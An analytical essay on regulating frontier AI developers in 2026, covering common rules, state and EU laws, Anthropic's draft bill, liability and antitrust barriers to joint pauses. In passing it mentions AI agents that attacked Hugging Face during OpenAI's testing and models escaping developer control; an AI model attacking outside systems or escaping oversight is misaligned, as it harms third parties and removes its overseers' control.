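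The medical software company Epic made a program that was meant to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of the facts it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. That made the program look accurate on past records but did little to warn doctors about cases they had not yet noticed.

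An unreliable program is of little use to a hospital, so a developer that neglects reliability loses sales. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to keep people in control of AI for the same reason, with regulation where the market falls short. But they agree with part of the argument about competition, writing that if a person has to approve every action, either the approval becomes a formality or the product loses to a less safe one.

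Their account fits hospitals and airlines better than it fits general-purpose agents. They wrote that they had not yet seen AI spread rapidly in high-stakes tasks, even without regulation. But OpenClaw, an agent with access to users' email and files, spread within months. People could install it without a committee's approval, a trial or a permit, and its mistakes could also affect people who didn't use it.

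Narayanan and Kapoor also assume that the risks of AI come mainly from its use, not its development. Customers' caution about adopting AI could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the agents.

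## Rules that bind all developers at once

A developer that restrains itself may lose customers to one that doesn't. A common rule, a restriction that binds all competing developers at once, addresses this problem. Suppose a business values one developer's agent at 100 and a rival's at 97. If only the first developer adopts a limit that lowers its agent's value by 5, to 95, the business switches to the rival. If the law imposes the same limit on both, the agents are worth 95 and 92, and the business stays with the first developer, though the agent it buys is still worth 5 less than it would be without the limit.

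Congress imposed a common rule on carmakers for seat belts in 1966. In Gan's model of three AI laboratories, a common rule reduces the risk of catastrophe much more than one laboratory's restraint does.

The same limit can cost one developer more than another. A law requiring misuse filters, for example, would favor companies that had learned to run them cheaply, as Anthropic has. Even when no developer may drop a limit, one can still win customers by meeting it in a way that annoys users less.

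### Where common rules leak

Suppose a developer outside the law's reach sells an agent worth 93 to the same business. A limit that takes 5 from the regulated agents lowers the best of them to 95, which is still ahead. A limit that takes 10 lowers it to 90, and the business switches. A common rule can therefore keep customers from leaving only if the limit takes away less than the regulated developers' lead. Limits on the pace of development reduce that lead directly. For example, a three-month delay at home halves a six-month lead over a foreign laboratory.

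A government can cover foreign developers by applying its rules to everyone who sells in its market. This stops foreign developers from winning customers there with less restricted products, but they can still train dangerous models in their own countries.

Rules are harder to apply to open models, because anyone can download the weights, run them privately and remove the refusals, and no regulator can recall the copies. The best open models are Chinese and some months behind the leading closed ones, so a legally required filter may keep a dangerous ability from criminals only until an open model catches up. Defenders could still use those months to repair vulnerable software, for example.

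Enforcement matters as much as coverage. In the two-developer game, a developer kept its limit if dropping it brought a penalty above 4. If regulators catch only one violation in ten, the penalty has to exceed 40 to have the same effect. A rule can also require documents without changing what a company does, since a developer could publish a careful description of its risks and keep training at full speed.

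### What governments had adopted by late 2026

The broadest American agreement has no legal force. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use.
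2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

The accord asks companies to make sure their models don't hack or access other systems in unintended ways, which is the closest it comes to limiting use. It sets no speed limit and creates no new regulatory requirements. An auditor can confirm that a company's controls work without judging whether they are strict enough.

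Trump called the accord morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start," while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord's text acknowledges that governments may eventually turn the measures into law.

Federal testing of new models before release is voluntary too. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that under an order Trump signed in June, companies can submit advanced models to the government up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft proposed 90 days, and PPC Land reports that Trump put off signing it after objections from industry, including Sacks. Companies that would lose time under a common rule can lobby to weaken it before it is adopted.

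The state laws are binding. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. But each company writes its own framework and can change it as long as it publishes the new version with a justification. In February, with the law already in force, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.

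New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. Anthropic took in about that much revenue every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so bad publicity probably deters developers more than the fine does.

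Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. The audits would let an outsider check whether a company keeps its promises, but the law doesn't regulate the pace of development.

The European Union's AI Act goes further and bans some uses, such as scoring people on their social behavior when this leads to unjustified treatment. Since August 2025 it has also placed duties on developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU, wherever they are based. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act excuses many open models, though not the most powerful ones, from some of the paperwork.

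The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties on general-purpose models since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act sets no general limit on the pace of development, but the Commission can also demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a model, which could delay a product.

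The proposed delays concern a different part of the act, the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

| Measure | Legally binding | Limit on use | Limit on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No | Models should not access systems in unintended ways | None |
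| Federal testing before release | No | None | Up to 30 days, for companies that take part |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Yes, the last two from January 2027 | None beyond the company's own framework | None beyond the company's own framework |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Bans some uses and requires safeguards against severe risks | None fixed, though the Commission can demand a model's withdrawal |

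Most of these measures make developers disclose more. Disclosure helps rivals who are willing to hold back together, since each can see more of what the others are doing, but it does little for a careful developer whose rival openly chooses to be less careful.

### Amodei's principles and Anthropic's draft bill

In his November essay, Amodei proposed that legislation should go beyond disclosure. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, summarize his five principles:

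- **Risk assessment.** A developer would assess each new frontier model when it starts training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing.** Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models. The government could block a release, internal use or even a training run.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would have access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors work inside banks.
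- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** Developers would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people.
- **Pacing.** An agency would hold back models that reach certain levels of ability without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power because it rewards companies for making models safer.

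The last two are limits on pace, and the power to block training could be another. They would also cover models that customers never see, such as the ones that attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. Parekh describes the combined powers as close to a license to train. OpenAI's essay, published the same day, also supported shared limits, but Parekh notes that it gave government no role and included no means of enforcement.

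Amodei argues that self-regulation isn't enough because a single company that doesn't restrain itself could endanger everyone. His proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation.

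Anthropic had asked Congress for much less a few weeks earlier. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove its case in federal court.

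Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July. Both bills would require outside evaluators and override state laws on frontier AI, including those of California, New York and Illinois. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that evaluators under Anthropic's draft could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits, which could create a race to the bottom among auditors instead of developers.

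Hashim also objected that the court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer and users. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. But Hashim said the draft's provisions on security, escaped models and automated AI research were better than the FRONTIER Act's.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft left out some things the company wants. He said the ideas about pacing were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could become law, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). Mowshowitz answered that a company's opening request anchors the negotiation, so a weak draft does damage even if the company would welcome a stronger law.

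Amodei's November principles address several of the critics' complaints. They call for licensed testers and a broader power to block models, and would let states go further than federal law in most areas. Anthropic had promised to rewrite the draft's language on state laws, but the principles are not yet a bill.

### Liability and insurance

Lawmakers can also make developers pay for the harm they cause others and let them choose their own limits. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance each year of doing $200 million of damage to strangers, an expected loss of $10 million. A permission rule that costs the developer $3 million would cut the chance to 1%. A developer that isn't liable would only lose money by adopting the rule, but a liable one would save $8 million in expected damages, so it would adopt the rule even if its rivals didn't.

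Liability also discourages safeguards that cost more than the harm they prevent. A further safeguard that cost $6 million and cut the chance of harm from 1% to 0.5% would reduce expected harm by only $1 million. A liable developer would leave it out, while a badly written regulation might require it.

Insurance could strengthen these incentives by replacing the uncertain cost of a future lawsuit with a yearly premium. An insurer that pays for accidents has reason to inspect a developer's safeguards and charge the developer less if they are good. If the law made insurance compulsory, a small company could not ignore the risk simply because it had too little money to pay damages.

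Neither tool works well for the largest disasters. Suppose a company worth $20 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the owners can lose only $20 billion, so their own expected loss is $20 million a year. They would turn down a safeguard that removed the danger for $50 million a year. Compulsory insurance for the full $100 billion would correct this, but private insurers are unlikely to offer that much, just as they would not for nuclear accidents in the 1950s.

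Liability can also reward companies for avoiding blame instead of avoiding harm. An article in The Conversation cites an American investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance software. Crash data had raised concern that the software might switch itself off just before an impact, which would leave the driver legally responsible. The article proposes that companies compete on comfort and service but share a minimum standard of safety.

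Amodei wants liability as well as regulation, so that a company could still be sued even if it followed the rules. This would give developers a reason to deal with dangers the rules don't cover.

### Why competition law makes a joint pause risky

Developers could also agree among themselves on a common limit. The Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. But Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that such an agreement might break the Sherman Act, the main American competition law.

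Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, a test called the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal whatever the justification. A joint pause is, on its face, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

Safety may not be an acceptable defense in an antitrust case. In 1978 an engineers' association argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because competition on price would endanger the public. The Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead acknowledges that judges might be more sympathetic to a pause that prevents a catastrophe, but a company that lost would owe three times the damages.

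The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous abilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models.

| Version | Legal risk | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Low | Weak, because nobody can rely on the others |
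| Each company signs a separate contract with a shared auditor | Moderate | Stronger |
| The companies sign a pausing agreement | High | Strongest, if they can check on one another |

Promises, checks and penalties make a pause more likely to last, but they are evidence of an illegal agreement. Anthropic's delays in November 2026 were legally safer because it acted alone.

In September, an antitrust suit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially harming paid subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The suit's claims are not evidence that the companies made such an agreement, but they could make company lawyers more cautious about discussing the pace of development with a rival.

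AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, a request the Trump administration called "moat-digging," according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption. Several warned that industries have long used safety to justify limiting competition, or that Congress would write a poor law.

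Many of those experts preferred guidance from the antitrust agencies, which is easier to change than a statute. But according to an article in Just Security, companies often wait months for an agency's opinion, which is too long when a danger is urgent. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* suggests that a professional body similar to the American Medical Association could instead forbid its members to build unsafe AI. It argues that courts might apply the rule of reason to such a ban, but does not claim that they would uphold it.

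Felstead argues that a law requiring developers to stop at certain levels of ability would largely remove the competition-law problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Government rules are therefore more important for limits on the pace of development. Competition law is much less of an obstacle to limits on use, since a company can refuse requests for help with weapons without consulting anyone.

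### The case against common rules

Opponents suspect that the companies asking for rules are the ones that can best afford them. A compliance bill of $10 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but 10% for one that takes in $100 million. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race it wants to slow. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

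Railway and stagecoach companies lobbied for Britain's walking-pace rule, which gives this suspicion some support. But lawmakers can exempt small companies, as New York does with its revenue threshold. Limits tied to a model's abilities also bind the leading company first and give its rivals time to catch up. A voluntary pact negotiated by the leading companies would protect less against self-dealing than a law debated in public.

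A rule that binds all developers can also make a bad limit permanent. One of the Chamber's experts warned that new technology could make a statute obsolete, and Anthropic has repeatedly had to revise its own safety policy. To address this, legislators can write the goal into law and let an agency update the details. Hashim criticized Anthropic's draft because it would override state laws without giving the Commerce Department the power to make such updates.

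A flexible agency is easier for politicians to misuse. The Pentagon's punishment of Anthropic in 2026 is a reason to worry about a government that can block any company's models. Amodei proposes a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, but stricter procedures also slow the response to a real emergency. Congress ended the seat belt interlock requirement after about 14 months, which is fast for a legislature but longer than many AI models stay in use.

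Other opponents worry about the benefits people would lose. Trump has vowed not to "stifle" a technology he says will surpass the Industrial Revolution. Amodei takes the loss seriously too. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

Suppose AI would bring treatments that save a million lives a year, and a rule binding all developers delays them by three months. The delay would lead to 250,000 deaths. If the rule is meant to prevent a catastrophe that would kill a billion people, it still saves lives on balance as long as it lowers the chance of that catastrophe by more than 1 in 4,000. Whether to accept the delay therefore depends on whether one thinks the danger is that large and that the extra time would reduce it. Narrow limits on use are easier to defend, because a filter that blocks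 weapons research need not delay a cancer drug if vetted biologists can get past it.

The most serious objection to limits on pace is that they could shrink the American lead over China. Lifland estimated that keeping Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. If the effect grew in proportion, a legal wait of 90 days would delay it by about three months, a large part of a lead measured in months. Amodei would protect the lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off its remote access to data centers and guarding American models against theft. He would also crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one.

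These measures have to work to give American developers more room to slow down. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has opposed Amodei on China all year. An agreement with China would reduce the need for the measures. In September the two governments took steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but that wouldn't commit either country to a pace of AI development.
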